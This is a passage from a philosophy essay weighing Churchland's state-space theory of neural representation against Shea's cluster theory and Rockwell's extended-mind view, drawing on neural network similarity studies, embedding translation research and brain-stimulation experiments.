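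Laakso and Cottrell used measurements of the light reflected from 627 colour samples. Each network had to classify every sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The researchers converted the samples into four different input codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of four species:

| Code | Input units | What the units received |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | The amount of light at each of 12 wavelengths, as a number from 0 to 1 |
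| Binary | 96 | The same 12 readings, each written as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | The same 12 readings, each as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's place in a list, from 001 to 627 |

For each code, the researchers trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. They used 523 of the samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop.

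The correlations between networks with the same input code were all above 0.87. They were also high between networks with different codes, all above 0.8 among those that used the real, binary and Gaussian codes and somewhat lower between those and the sequential networks. The hidden layers grouped colours much as people do, even though the raw measurements of light didn't.

Some of this agreement was present before training. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the codes to differ, but the distances between samples in the real and Gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, so it's unsurprising that the hidden layers also agreed. The binary code is more informative because its correlation with these two was only about 0.6 before training. The sequential code is the most striking because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. But the researchers had numbered the samples in order of colour,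 beginning with 115 reds and 120 yellows, so a sample's number already contained information about its category.

All the networks also learned the same five labels. Any network that succeeds at this task tends to put two reds close together and a red and a blue further apart. This alone produces some correlation between the lists, however the networks arrange the five groups. So the correlations don't measure how similarly the networks arranged the groups, for instance whether they put purple closer to blue than to yellow.

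In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Shea describes the fuller version, published in 2000, in which the hidden layers had between one and ten units. They ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest apart and compared the networks' rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores were high except in comparisons involving networks with fewer than three hidden units. A layer with ten units can therefore arrange colours in much the same way as a layer with three.

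### Similar activity or similar meaning?

Churchland called these results a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that they had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, whereas he had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. The question he answered also arises for any machine that can be built in more than one way. For example, an amplifier can be built with valves or transistors, and we can explain what the two versions have in common without mentioning meaning.

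Fodor and Lepore also give an example in which one space contains another. Suppose one person classifies things only by whether they are hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person uses these three dimensions and a fourth for how animate things are. Both put rocks in the same place on the first three dimensions, but the second person thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore think it's implausible that the two have similar concepts of a rock, even though the first person's space fits inside the second's.

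This is a good objection to the idea that a shared part of two spaces guarantees shared content. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which compares distances across each whole space. If the second person's beliefs about animacy affected the layout, rocks would lie nearer to animals and further from bricks than in the first person's space, and the correlation would fall.

Their argument about brain states is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern across a group of neurons makes an animal flee. We put the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, into a larger brain. The pattern can still occur, but it may no longer make the animal flee, because that depends on which other neurons the group connects to. The distances between the group's patterns can stay the same while their effects change completely.

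Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content is useful unless we can say when two contents are the same. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Imitation diamonds are made to be similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. Explanations of what people do often depend on small differences like these, and we can't tell from an overall similarity of 0.87 which differences remain.

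Shea agrees that similarity of content makes no sense unless identity does, but he thinks Churchland can define identity as a perfect match, even if no two brains ever achieve one. This makes similarity of content coherent but doesn't show how an imperfect match could explain why someone buys the real diamond. To explain that, we need to know whether the person's brain treats diamonds and imitations differently, and two patterns can be close together and still fall on opposite sides of a boundary between regions. This is a reason to look for content in the regions rather than in the distances between patterns.

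### Clusters as vehicles of content

Shea develops this idea into a theory of content for simple networks. He thinks both sides of the dispute were held back by assuming that each hidden unit represents a feature, so that a pattern across the layer represents a combination of features. On this assumption, adding a unit adds a feature, and networks of different sizes can't have the same contents. Shea proposes instead that the vehicles are clusters of points in the hidden layer's state space. Two networks can sort the same samples into the same clusters even if one has ten hidden units and the other three.

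Shea compares a cluster to a digit in a computer. The computer treats every voltage below about 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1, so we can describe what it computes without knowing the exact voltages. Similarly, we can describe a network as turning inputs into clusters and clusters into outputs. He allows that differences within a cluster may sometimes matter to later processing, in which case we need a second, finer description.

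To find the content of a cluster, one checks which correctly classified training samples fall in it. The cluster represents the property that these samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, if that property is relevant to the network's task. For example, in the network that converted letters into speech sounds, the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although the network was trained only to identify individual sounds. Another network learned to predict the next word in a text, and its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs and animate from inanimate nouns.

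Shea calls these properties contents, and not just convenient labels, because they help explain how networks deal with new samples. A new sample produces an input that the network has never received, but the resulting pattern often falls in an existing cluster, and the network then gives the right answer. We can explain this success if the sample has the property that the cluster represents. If the pattern falls in the cluster but the sample lacks the property, the network has misrepresented the sample.

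Shea illustrates the opposite outcome with an often repeated story about a network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on the original photographs but failed completely on a new batch. The photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. The researchers never published the failure, so the details may be unreliable, but such a case is possible. It shows that a layout can mislead, because a tank detector and a morning-light detector could produce the same two clusters on the original photographs.

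Shea's theory gives a clear answer about what the sonar network represents because it doesn't derive content from geometry alone. Distances between activation patterns determine which patterns belong to the same cluster, but the training samples and the task determine what the cluster represents. The researchers decided what the outputs meant when they chose the task, and Shea accepts that the hidden layer's contents derive from those of the outputs. The sonar network represents mines because it was trained to detect them, so an identical network trained on peaches would represent ripe peaches instead.

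Shea also gives Laakso and Cottrell's results a more modest role than Churchland did. If two networks learn the same task from the same samples and arrange their clusters in the same way, Shea thinks we can conclude that the clusters have the same contents. But on his theory, two networks could also have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements. For Churchland, a different arrangement is a different map, so the contents differ too.

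Townsend's colour networks consistently arranged colours in ways that matched human judgments. But his simple face-recognition networks could arrange the same categories of face differently, and some of the arrangements seemed to reflect accidents of the network more than similarity between the faces. According to Churchland's theory, two networks that arrange the faces differently have different concepts of the same person, whereas according to Shea's they can have the same concept as long as each has a cluster for that person. Shea's theory seems better at explaining why both networks correctly name the person in a photograph. Churchland's may be better at explaining why they make different mistakes, since a network is more likely to confuse people whose regions are close together.

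Shea's defence of clusters has a weakness, however. He argues that a network can ensure similar treatment for two patterns only by bringing them close together. Yet a single downstream unit can treat very different patterns alike. With weights of 2 and −1, the patterns (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 1.0) both give it an input of 0.8, although the two points are about 0.89 apart. Shea knows that some weights bring distant points together, and he claims that only closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. But a trained network has particular weights, which may make some distances irrelevant to all later processing. A cluster found by measuring distances may therefore not be a group that the network treats alike.

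Neuroscientists often require more than a pattern in the data to call activity a representation. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) write that interpreting activity as a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They suggest testing this by changing the activity and observing what the animal does.

### Matching the spaces of large models

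None of Laakso and Cottrell's networks had more than 15 hidden and output units, and their result may have depended on how simple their task was. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that large networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar spaces. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures in a vision model's space, and for its caption, the ten closest captions in a language model's space. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures.

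Better language models agreed more with the vision models, even though the language models had learned from text. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the apparent convergence is an artefact, because common measures of similarity tend to give higher scores to larger networks. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall layout disappeared, but items still had some of the same neighbours in different networks. This result fits a theory based on regions better than one like Churchland's, which requires the distances themselves to match.

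The researchers in these studies, like Laakso and Cottrell, used their knowledge of which caption belonged to which picture, or which colour sample had produced which pattern, to decide which points to compare. If we paired each mine with the peach that produced the same input, the correlation between the mine network and the peach network would be exactly 1. A high score shows that two layouts match under a pairing that comes from outside the networks.

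In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one language model's embeddings into another's without paired examples. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model converts a passage of text, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The two models had processed different passages, so the network never received embeddings of the same passage from both. Its translations had to be indistinguishable from the second model's real embeddings, preserve the distances between passages, and return to the original embeddings when translated back.

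For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own embeddings of the same passages. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. In some tests, the researchers shuffled more than 8,000 embeddings, and the method matched every one correctly.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the geometry of a space can show which point in one network corresponds to which point in another. It largely answers Fodor and Lepore's question about spaces with different dimensions. But both models had learned from large amounts of human writing about roughly the same things. And we can use the translation to learn what an embedding is about only because we already know which passages produce embeddings in the second model. If we knew this for neither model, we could match their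 points perfectly and still not know that any of them was about a tax return or a dog.

A match between spaces can also have more than one explanation. Neuroscientists use a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that findings about whether deep networks resemble the primate visual system could conflict because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms from these comparisons. In an example from the philosopher Marco Facchin, a smiling face and a puppy might produce similar activity because the person finds both pleasant, and not because the brain represents them as similar.

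### Can a space of possible patterns be a map?

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin raises a more basic objection to calling an activation space a map. The paper uses the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski's widely accepted definition of structural representation, of which maps are the standard example. The definition has four conditions. The vehicle must have a structure similar to that of its target, and this similarity must help guide action. The vehicle must also be usable when the target is absent, as a map is when someone plans a journey at home, and the system that uses it must be able to detect its errors.

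Facchin argues that activation spaces fail the first condition. The parts of a paper map, such as the dots for Paris and Rome, are all on the paper at the same time, but a layer of neurons can have only one activation pattern at a time. When someone sees Mary, the layer is at one point in the space, and the points for everyone else are patterns it could have had. Facchin concludes that these points can't be parts of one physical vehicle. The whole space is a set of possible patterns, which is an abstract object and so can't be a component of a mechanism in the brain. The individual patterns are physical, but a single pattern doesn't have parts arranged like the population of faces.

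Churchland could reply that the map is in the connections, which are all present at once and last for years. This fits his comparison of the learned layout with a stored street map. Facchin answers that knowledge in a network is spread out, so one connection contributes to many contents and one content depends on many connections. A map in which every dot stood partly for Paris, partly for Rome and partly for a thousand other places wouldn't meet the definition either. Others are more confident that the brain has structural representations. For example, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* maintains that neuroscientists have observed, measured and manipulated neural representations in the laboratory.

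Facchin's argument weakens Churchland's theory of content less than it might seem to. It shows that an activation space isn't a map in the way that a sheet of paper is. But Facchin allows that the similarity between a set of patterns and a set of things in the world might help determine what each pattern represents. The pattern for Mary would then be the vehicle, and its relations to other possible patterns would contribute to its content, much as a note on a piano has its place in the scale even when nobody plays the other notes. The argument counts against the stronger claim that the shape of the map itself has effects in the brain, because at any moment only the current pattern and the connections can have effects.

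### What distances can settle

Suppose we know that two networks deal with the same three people, but not which region in one network corresponds to which region in the other. There are six ways to pair the regions. If the distances between regions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 within each network, only one pairing preserves them all, so we can find the correct pairing from geometry alone. If all the distances are 0.4, every pairing preserves them, and we can't tell which is correct. With ten regions there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, but if the layout is irregular enough, at most one of them will fit. Real spaces are large and uneven, which helps to single out one pairing and explains how a translation between embeddings could succeed without any paired examples.

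All of this depends on the assumption that the networks deal with the same people. We can't tell from the distances whether the regions represent people at all. We also can't tell what later parts of the network do with a pattern, because that depends on the outgoing weights. To find out what the regions represent, we need to know what the network's inputs come from, what it learned from or what its outputs are for.

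Claim (a) is therefore false if it means that a region's place in a space is sufficient for its content. It may still be true that regions in the same place have the same content when the networks learned about the same things, from similar inputs and for the same task. Churchland needs only this weaker claim to explain how two people can share the concept of a face, because people learn about faces in similar surroundings.

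However, this doesn't yet establish Rockwell's view. The mine region may need a history with real mines to represent them, but it doesn't follow that mines are part of the network's state. Similarly, a footprint is the print of a particular boot because that boot made it, but the boot isn't part of the footprint.

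## What speaks for treating the neural state as exhaustive?

Churchland identifies mental states with activation patterns, which commits him to claim (b), that a full description of the neural state leaves out nothing that makes the mental state what it is. The claim has two parts. The first, which I will call dependence, is that mental states never differ unless the neural states do. The second is that nothing outside the neural state is part of the mental state.

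If the second part is true, so is the first, because any difference in mental state would be a difference in neural state. But the first part, dependence, could hold even if the second is false. In a list of pairs where the second number is always double the first, such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), no two pairs differ unless their first numbers differ, but each pair still contains a second number. Similarly, every change in someone's mental state might come with a change in her brain, even if the mental state also included her hand.

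The same activity in the sonar network could represent a mine or a ripe peach. This counts against dependence if content is part of what makes a mental state what it is. A defender of claim (b) has to reply that two mental states can be the same even if they are about different things, much as two footprints can have the same shape even if different boots made them.

Rockwell (2009), in *Minds, Intrinsic Properties, and Madhyamaka Buddhism*, imagines a more direct counterexample to dependence. A woman can tell two shades of green apart, but a thorough brain scan finds no difference in activity that could explain how. Rockwell would take this to mean that the light in front of her partly makes up her experience. His argument doesn't need this case, though. Even if every mental change requires a change in the brain, he argues, the brain state might not be enough for the mental state, just as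 a car needs spark plugs but can't run on spark plugs alone.

### Does behaviour depend only on the brain?

Fodor rejected Churchland's theory of content, but in *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that psychologists should classify mental states by what is in the brain. *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* sets out the general argument, which has two premises. Scientists classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about, and a thing's causal powers depend only on its own physical properties. So if psychology is a science, two people whose brains are physically identical must be in the same psychological state. Fodor supported the second premise for psychology by pointing out that an animal's surroundings affect its behaviour only by affecting its nervous system. He called this dependence on the brain "our only plausible account" of how mental states could cause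 anything.

In both the sonar network and the fruit scanner, the downstream unit responds to a given pattern in the same way, whether the network learned from mines or peaches. We can therefore explain why the unit switched on without knowing which the network learned from.

Fodor had in mind Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound other than H₂O. A woman on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth both want a drink of what they call "water". Their thoughts are about different liquids, but Fodor thinks psychologists should treat the thoughts as the same. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, agrees with this classification but thinks Fodor gives the wrong reason for it. The twins show only that one sort of relation to the environment doesn't affect what a thought can cause,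 while Fodor's principle requires that no relation to the environment does. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* denies both that scientists in general classify things as Fodor supposes and that mental causes would become a mystery if psychologists didn't.

Figdor questions whether the brain's structure is as local as the argument assumes. Whether something counts as a certain type of neural structure may depend partly on the thinker's environment. If so, a full description of the brain might have to mention the world outside it, and whatever depends on neural structure wouldn't depend on the brain alone.

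Rockwell makes the more sweeping objection that nothing has causal powers all by itself. We call a knife sharp because it cuts butter, paper and wood, but each cut depends on the material as well as the knife. An explosion depends on oxygen as much as on the match, but we mention only the match because we take the oxygen for granted. For Rockwell, saying that a brain has an intrinsic power to produce thoughts is like saying that opium has a power to cause sleep. Both statements name what needs explaining without explaining it. A real explanation describes relations among the parts of a thing, or between the thing and its surroundings, and which relations we treat as internal depends on our purposes.

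This is a good reason not to treat causal powers as a kind of substance stored in the skull. But Fodor needs only the weaker premise that identical brains in identical circumstances produce identical behaviour. Two knives with identical blades cut identical loaves equally well, and if one fails, we look for a difference in the blades or the loaves. Rockwell's argument doesn't undermine comparisons like this. It also gives us no reason to extend the mind into the world, since bread isn't part of a knife just because the knife needs something to cut. Rockwell himself allows that neuroscientists may sometimes do best to draw the mind's boundary around the nervous system.

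On this more modest reading, Fodor's argument supports dependence. It gives a criterion for counting two mental states as the same if we classify them by what they cause, but it doesn't identify the parts of a mental state.

### Producing the activity without the stimulus

If a mental state is nothing more than neural activity, we should be able to produce it by producing the activity, whatever means we use. *Biological and bionic hands* describes an early success. Starting in the 1930s, the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues applied electricity to the surface of the brain to find where patients' epileptic seizures began. When they stimulated the primary somatosensory cortex, which deals with touch, patients reported numbness, tingling and sometimes pain at particular places on the body, and the sensation shifted to a different place when the surgeons moved the electrode.

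Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained two macaques to make fine comparisons between the frequencies of two vibrations applied one after the other to a fingertip. When they replaced one or both vibrations with trains of electrical pulses to neurons in the touch cortex, the monkeys could still make the comparison. The review *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* concludes that activity in this circuit was enough to start all the later neural processes involved in the task. The monkeys' choices don't show whether the pulses felt like vibrations, because an unfamiliar buzz that varied with the pulse rate would have worked equally well.

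Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, came closer to testing Churchland's picture, because they looked for clusters in a state space and then activated one of them. They limited how much water nine mice could drink and trained them to lick a spout when one pattern of moving stripes (the Go pattern) appeared on a screen, but not when the stripes were at right angles to those in the Go pattern. The mice's score was their rate of correct licks minus their rate of wrong ones. On the first day they licked at 83 per cent of the Go patterns and 52 per cent of the others, a score of 31 per cent. After about ten days, their average score was 97 per cent.

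Meanwhile, the researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex and wrote the activity in each interval of about a fifth of a second as a vector. The Go pattern reliably produced vectors in a single cluster, which involved about 14 neurons. They called such a group of neurons an ensemble. They identified a few neurons that could set off the whole ensemble and learned to activate these individually with laser light.

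When the stripes were faint, activating two of these neurons improved the mice's performance. With no stripes at all, activating two could make a mouse lick, as long as the rest of the ensemble also became active. When a mouse licked at the wrong stripes of its own accord, its neural activity was similar to the Go ensemble's, as one would expect if it had mistaken them for the right ones.

The results suggest that ensembles implement internal representations of perceptual states. But the mice had learned that the Go stripes meant water, so their licking doesn't show whether the ensemble represented the stripes, the coming water, or the need to lick.

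In another experiment, the activity had no such link with a reward. *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles* reports that researchers showed mice a single pattern of stripes and made the neurons that responded sensitive to light. Eleven days later, they activated those neurons with flashes of light and gave the mice electric shocks, without showing them any stripes. About twelve hours after the shocks, the mice froze more in response to the original stripes than to stripes at another angle (p = 0.008, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the angle didn't matter). The researchers conclude that the light had produced a percept of stripes at the original angle.

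A less ambitious explanation is that the shocks may have linked those neurons to fear, so that the real stripes later caused fear by activating the same neurons. In that case, the mice needn't have seen anything when the light came on.

People can describe what they feel, which helps with this problem. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025) describes three men with tetraplegia who adjusted electrical stimulation of their own touch cortex to match virtual objects, without knowing which settings they were changing. They reported vivid sensations that suited the objects, though vision contributed to what they felt. Without visual cues, they could still match the resulting stimulation patterns to the right objects more often than chance, and they tended to confuse objects that would feel alike. So an artificial pattern can produce a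 fairly specific experience, not only the tingling that Penfield's patients reported.

### Sufficient in what circumstances?

Activating two neurons was sufficient to make a mouse lick, given that the mouse was thirsty and trained and had a working tongue, just as striking a match is sufficient to light it if there is oxygen. Each of these experiments changed a small part of a living animal's neural state and left the rest of the animal as it was, so none of them could show what the activity would amount to without a body.

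Someone who thinks the neural state is exhaustive can account for the role of training, because training changes the connections between neurons, and those connections are part of the neural state. Two brains that match in all their connections and activity have to behave alike, even if only one has been trained. Thirst is also partly a state of the brain. So the need for training and thirst shows that the activity of 14 neurons isn't sufficient, which is a problem for claim (a) when it concerns a small population of neurons, but not for claim (b).

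In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) gave rats a new sense by fixing an infrared sensor to their heads and using its output to stimulate their touch cortex. The rats learned to use the signals, and developed ways of exploring their surroundings to tell one infrared source from another. Activity that normally carries information about touch now carried information about light that rats can't see.

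The obvious explanation for an advocate of the joint-relation account is that the content changed because the rat had a new sense organ. But an advocate of claim (b) can say that the rat's brain changed as it learned, so its mental states changed with it. Both explanations fit, and to decide between them we would need two rats in exactly the same neural state, one with an infrared sensor and one without.

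The men in the stimulation experiments felt objects that were not there. This rules out a crude version of the joint-relation account, in which every sensation of an object includes the object, but Rockwell doesn't hold that version.

### Dreams, imagery and false alarms

Brains also produce experiences of absent things without electrodes. Someone asleep in a dark room may dream of Mary's face, someone awake may picture it, and someone with a fever may hallucinate it. In each case, no light from Mary's face is reaching the person's eyes. If the experience can be the same without her, it is natural to think she is not part of it even when she is present.

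The brain adds to its input in ordinary vision too. Some drawings make us see the edges of a shape where the paper is blank. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) describes neurons in the mouse visual cortex that respond to such illusory edges. When researchers activated neurons of this kind with light, the activity spread to complete a larger pattern there.

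Rockwell has two answers. In a passage that Stein quotes, Rockwell grants that the brain may sometimes have experiences without outside stimuli, but insists that "at least some of our experiences" would not occur even if we recreated all the appropriate neural activity. On this view, dreams are exceptions. Rockwell treats afterimages, the coloured patches we see after looking at a bright light, in a similar way, borrowing the psychologist J. J. Gibson's description of them as "a psychological curiosity". That description seems too dismissive when extended to dreams and mental images, which are a regular part of most people's lives. Rockwell also needs to say what distinguishes the experiences that the brain can produce alone from those it can't.

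His other option is to deny that seeing Mary and dreaming of her are the same mental state, even if the dreamer can't tell the difference. Philosophers call this position disjunctivism. A forgery may be indistinguishable from a banknote, but it isn't one, because it didn't come from the bank. Likewise, if seeing Mary is a relation to Mary, a dream can't be a case of seeing her, however similar the two feel. This reply is consistent, but by giving it he concedes that what a dream and a perception have in common could be entirely neural.

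The argument from dreams also has a gap, because it assumes that the dreamer's brain is in the same state as the brain of someone who sees Mary. If it isn't, the dream is a different neural state as well as a different experience, and it doesn't show whether the neural state of seeing Mary would be enough for that experience without her. The dreamer also has a body, and a brain that learned from waking life what faces look like. Dreams show that an experience can occur without its usual object in view, but they don't show that it could occur in a brain that had no body.

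### Losing part of the brain

People with agnosia can't recognise certain things, such as faces, although their eyes work. Stein explains this in Churchland's terms as the result of an injury that prevents activity in the region of the state space that represents the lost feature, so the person can no longer represent it. He adds that this account of the loss "seems exhaustive".

The neural state may be exhaustive as an account of what went wrong after a brain injury. If the injury alone explains why someone stopped recognising faces, we don't need to look for a change in the faces. But a complete explanation of a breakdown can leave out some of what normal function requires. Suppose an injury holds the first unit at 0 in the small network with weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. The input to the third unit can then never rise above 0, so that unit never switches on. Activity in the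 first unit is therefore necessary for the third to switch on, but it isn't sufficient, because the pattern (0.7, 1.0) gives an input of only 0.4.

Experimenters can create a similar loss and then reverse it. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* describes a study of eight mice that had to tell a target image from a distractor. The mice chose at random when researchers silenced their visual cortex before the image appeared, but they could choose accurately when the researchers let the cortex respond for about 80 milliseconds first. The mice needed their visual cortex only briefly for the task, and most of its neurons fired once or not at all in that time.

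It can be hard to establish that a particular ensemble is necessary for a behaviour. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues also disrupted the Go ensemble by activating unrelated neurons while the Go stripes were on the screen. This reduced the share of Go patterns that the ensemble responded to from 88 per cent to about 4 per cent. Yet the mice's average score fell only from 81.5 to 66.8 per cent. Since the score is the rate of correct licks minus the rate of wrong ones, the mice must still have licked at about two-thirds or more of the Go patterns. The paper's summary describes ensembles as apparently "necessary and sufficient for behavior", but these scores suggest that the mice could usually manage without this one. Other neurons in the visual cortex, which the researchers weren't recording, may have carried the same information.

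Evidence from injuries also doesn't single out the brain. Destroying someone's retinas prevents her from seeing, just as destroying her visual cortex does. If we infer from the loss that the cortex is part of the state of seeing, we should infer that the retinas are too. Advocates of claim (b) would say that the retinas only supply the brain with signals, but they need another argument to show this.

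### The brain in a vat

Philosophers often imagine a living brain kept in a vat, its nerves connected to a machine that supplies exactly the signals it would have received from a body. The brain goes through the same activity as before, and most people who hear the story naturally suppose that its owner notices no difference. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) attribute this to the intuition that a working human brain is sufficient on its own for our subjective mental life.

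Rockwell first replies that nobody has tried the experiment. Even if all its activity were the same, the brain might feel disembodied or have only a pale imitation of the experience of a tree. He thinks this is an empirical question that no thought experiment can answer, though he isn't sure a suitable test makes sense.

Rockwell's other reply follows the philosopher John Dewey in denying that experience consists of separate moments like the frames of a film. Looking at a tree is an activity that lasts for minutes or hours, in which the viewer moves and the scene changes accordingly. An electrode that produces a green patch is easy to imagine, but the machine would have to do much more. It would have to respond to everything the brain tried to do, in a way that obeyed the laws of nature, and simulate a body as well. Rockwell concludes that such a machine would be a world, not a simulation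 of one, so the brain's experiences would still come from a brain, a body and a world, though the last two would be made of silicon.

Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) similarly argue in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* that any vat that worked adequately would be a surrogate body, so what we had imagined as an isolated brain would really be an embodied agent.

These replies show that the story leaves more than the brain in place. But a defender of claim (b) can change the machine. Suppose scientists record every signal that enters a woman's brain during a walk, then play the recording to an exact duplicate of her brain that starts in the same state. If brains follow deterministic laws, the duplicate goes through the same activity. The recording doesn't respond to what the duplicate does, so if the duplicate had tried to turn left where the woman turned right, the signals would have continued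 as though it had turned right. It is hard to call the recording a world that the brain interacts with, yet if the neural state is exhaustive, the duplicate has the full experience of a walk.

Rockwell considers a related case, in which the right brain states occur by miracle or by chance. He says we can't possibly know that they would be enough. He seems right, but this counts equally against anyone who claims to know that they wouldn't be.

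It also creates a difficulty for his suggestion that we wait for the experiment. Suppose that the brain in the vat did feel disembodied. To tell us, it would have to send different signals to its speech muscles, or to whatever had replaced them, so its activity would have to differ from that of a brain in a body. But the experiment requires the activity to be the same, so the brain will report an ordinary walk whether or not it feels disembodied. Fodor's argument about the causes of behaviour applies here too, and the result is awkward for both sides, because no report could reveal a difference in experience that had no effect on the brain.

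### The advantage of detail

Stein sees a practical reason to prefer the eliminativist account in some cases. When we want to know how someone represents a particular face, describing the activation pattern and its place in the state space gives more detail than anything we could say about her relation to the environment. The detail can be surprising. Nobody could have worked out from photographs of faces what the middle units of Cottrell's network would respond to, or how face cells in primates would code a face. Watching the stripes and the licking would not have revealed which two neurons would set off a whole ensemble.

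This makes the neural description indispensable for certain questions, but not complete. A telephone's circuit diagram explains how the phone turns sound into electrical signals in more detail than any other description, but we can't learn from it who is calling. Similarly, researchers had to show animals faces and stripes before they could say what any of the neurons coded. The detailed description of the activity is about neurons, while the description of what the activity represents also includes things outside the head.

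Rockwell could accept all of this, since he thinks different sciences need to draw the boundary of the mind in different places. An advocate of claim (b) needs to add that the detailed description explains everything we want to explain about a mental state. That would be a strong argument, but it would depend on how much of perception and action we could explain without mentioning the body and the world.

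### What would support exhaustiveness?

Fodor's argument and the evidence from injuries are reasons to believe that mental states depend on the brain. Some experiences can also occur without their usual objects present, as in the stimulation experiments and dreams. Rockwell can accept these results and still say that the mental state includes more than the brain, just as a pair of numbers includes more than its first member.

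Direct support for exhaustiveness would require finding the same mental state when the body and surroundings changed but the whole neural state stayed the same. One test would compare the two people with matching brains, only one of whom has a hand in cold water. Both would say that their hand was cold, because the same brain activity would produce the same words, so their reports couldn't decide between Churchland and Rockwell. More data about their brains couldn't either. The case for exhaustiveness therefore depends largely on whether anyone can show that counting the hand and the water as parts of the state explains more than counting them as its causes.

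## What speaks for including the body and the environment?

Rockwell thinks we decide for practical reasons whether a hand in cold water is part of a mental state or one of its causes, so the answer may change with our purpose. This is a more unusual claim than saying that the mind is larger than the brain, and his evidence supports some parts of it better than others.

### A mind with a moving border

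Rockwell criticizes what he calls Cartesian materialism, the dominant form of the theory that the mind is the brain. Descartes thought the mind was a non-physical thing, distinct from the body. Materialists rejected this, but many put the brain in the mind's place and still treated the body and the world as outside the mind. (Daniel Dennett uses the same term for a different idea, that everything comes together in consciousness at one place in the brain.) In a passage that Stein quotes, Rockwell complains that Fodor wanted to study mental states as a system complete within the brain. Rockwell thinks Churchland "almost breaks free" of this picture. He also suggests that neuroscience could end up "eliminating the whole concept of brain", much as Churchland expects it to eliminate belief.

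Rockwell describes the mind as a behavioral field, comparing it to a magnetic field, whose borders fluctuate over time. Unlike a magnet's, the mind's borders depend on goals and purposes. Following Heidegger, he says that someone hammering skilfully is one with the hammer. If the hammer breaks, it becomes an object in front of her, and if she then drives off, she is one with the car. The borders also depend on the purposes of the person studying the mind, so two sciences can put them in different places without either being wrong.

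Rockwell rejects some readers' conclusion that this makes us one with everything. There must be a line between self and world at any given moment, Rockwell argues, because otherwise there would be no world for anyone to live in, but the line doesn't have to be sharp or permanent. The United States and Canada are two countries even though nobody can locate the border between them to the millionth of a millimetre.

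Rockwell can include the body and the environment and still keep Churchland's vocabulary of state spaces, because a dimension of a state space can stand for any quantity that changes, such as the angle of an elbow or the brightness of a lamp. Rockwell also often uses the idea of attractors. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from a range of starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its sides. One could describe a horse's walk and its trot as two attractors of a system that includes nerves, legs and ground. According to Stein, Rockwell uses "representation" for states of brain and body that sensory input triggers and that govern movement. On that usage, a representation need not be confined to the brain.

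Rockwell has also argued that a system moving among attractors can behave just like a program in LISP, a language long used in artificial intelligence. The philosopher Andy Clark objected in *Commentary on "The Modularity of Dynamic Systems"* that producing the same behaviour isn't enough. A purely physical description of a computer also fits everything the computer does, yet we may still need the program to understand how it processes information. Clark wanted Rockwell to show that the new description explains more, or at least no less. The joint-relation account has to meet the same standard, because a state space with extra dimensions for the hand and the water could be accurate without helping us understand anything new about feeling cold.

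### Twin Earth and Otto's notebook

Many philosophers already accept that what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the thinker. This is content externalism, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge defended. On this view, the woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth think about different liquids because only one of them has lived among H₂O.

Content externalism is weaker than Rockwell's view because it allows the vehicle of a thought to be entirely in the head. In the sonar network, for example, the vehicle was a pattern in the hidden layer, even though the network's history with mines helped to fix what the pattern represented. Wilson (2013), in *Ten questions concerning extended cognition*, accepts that minds extend beyond the body but doesn't think content externalism provides a good argument for this.

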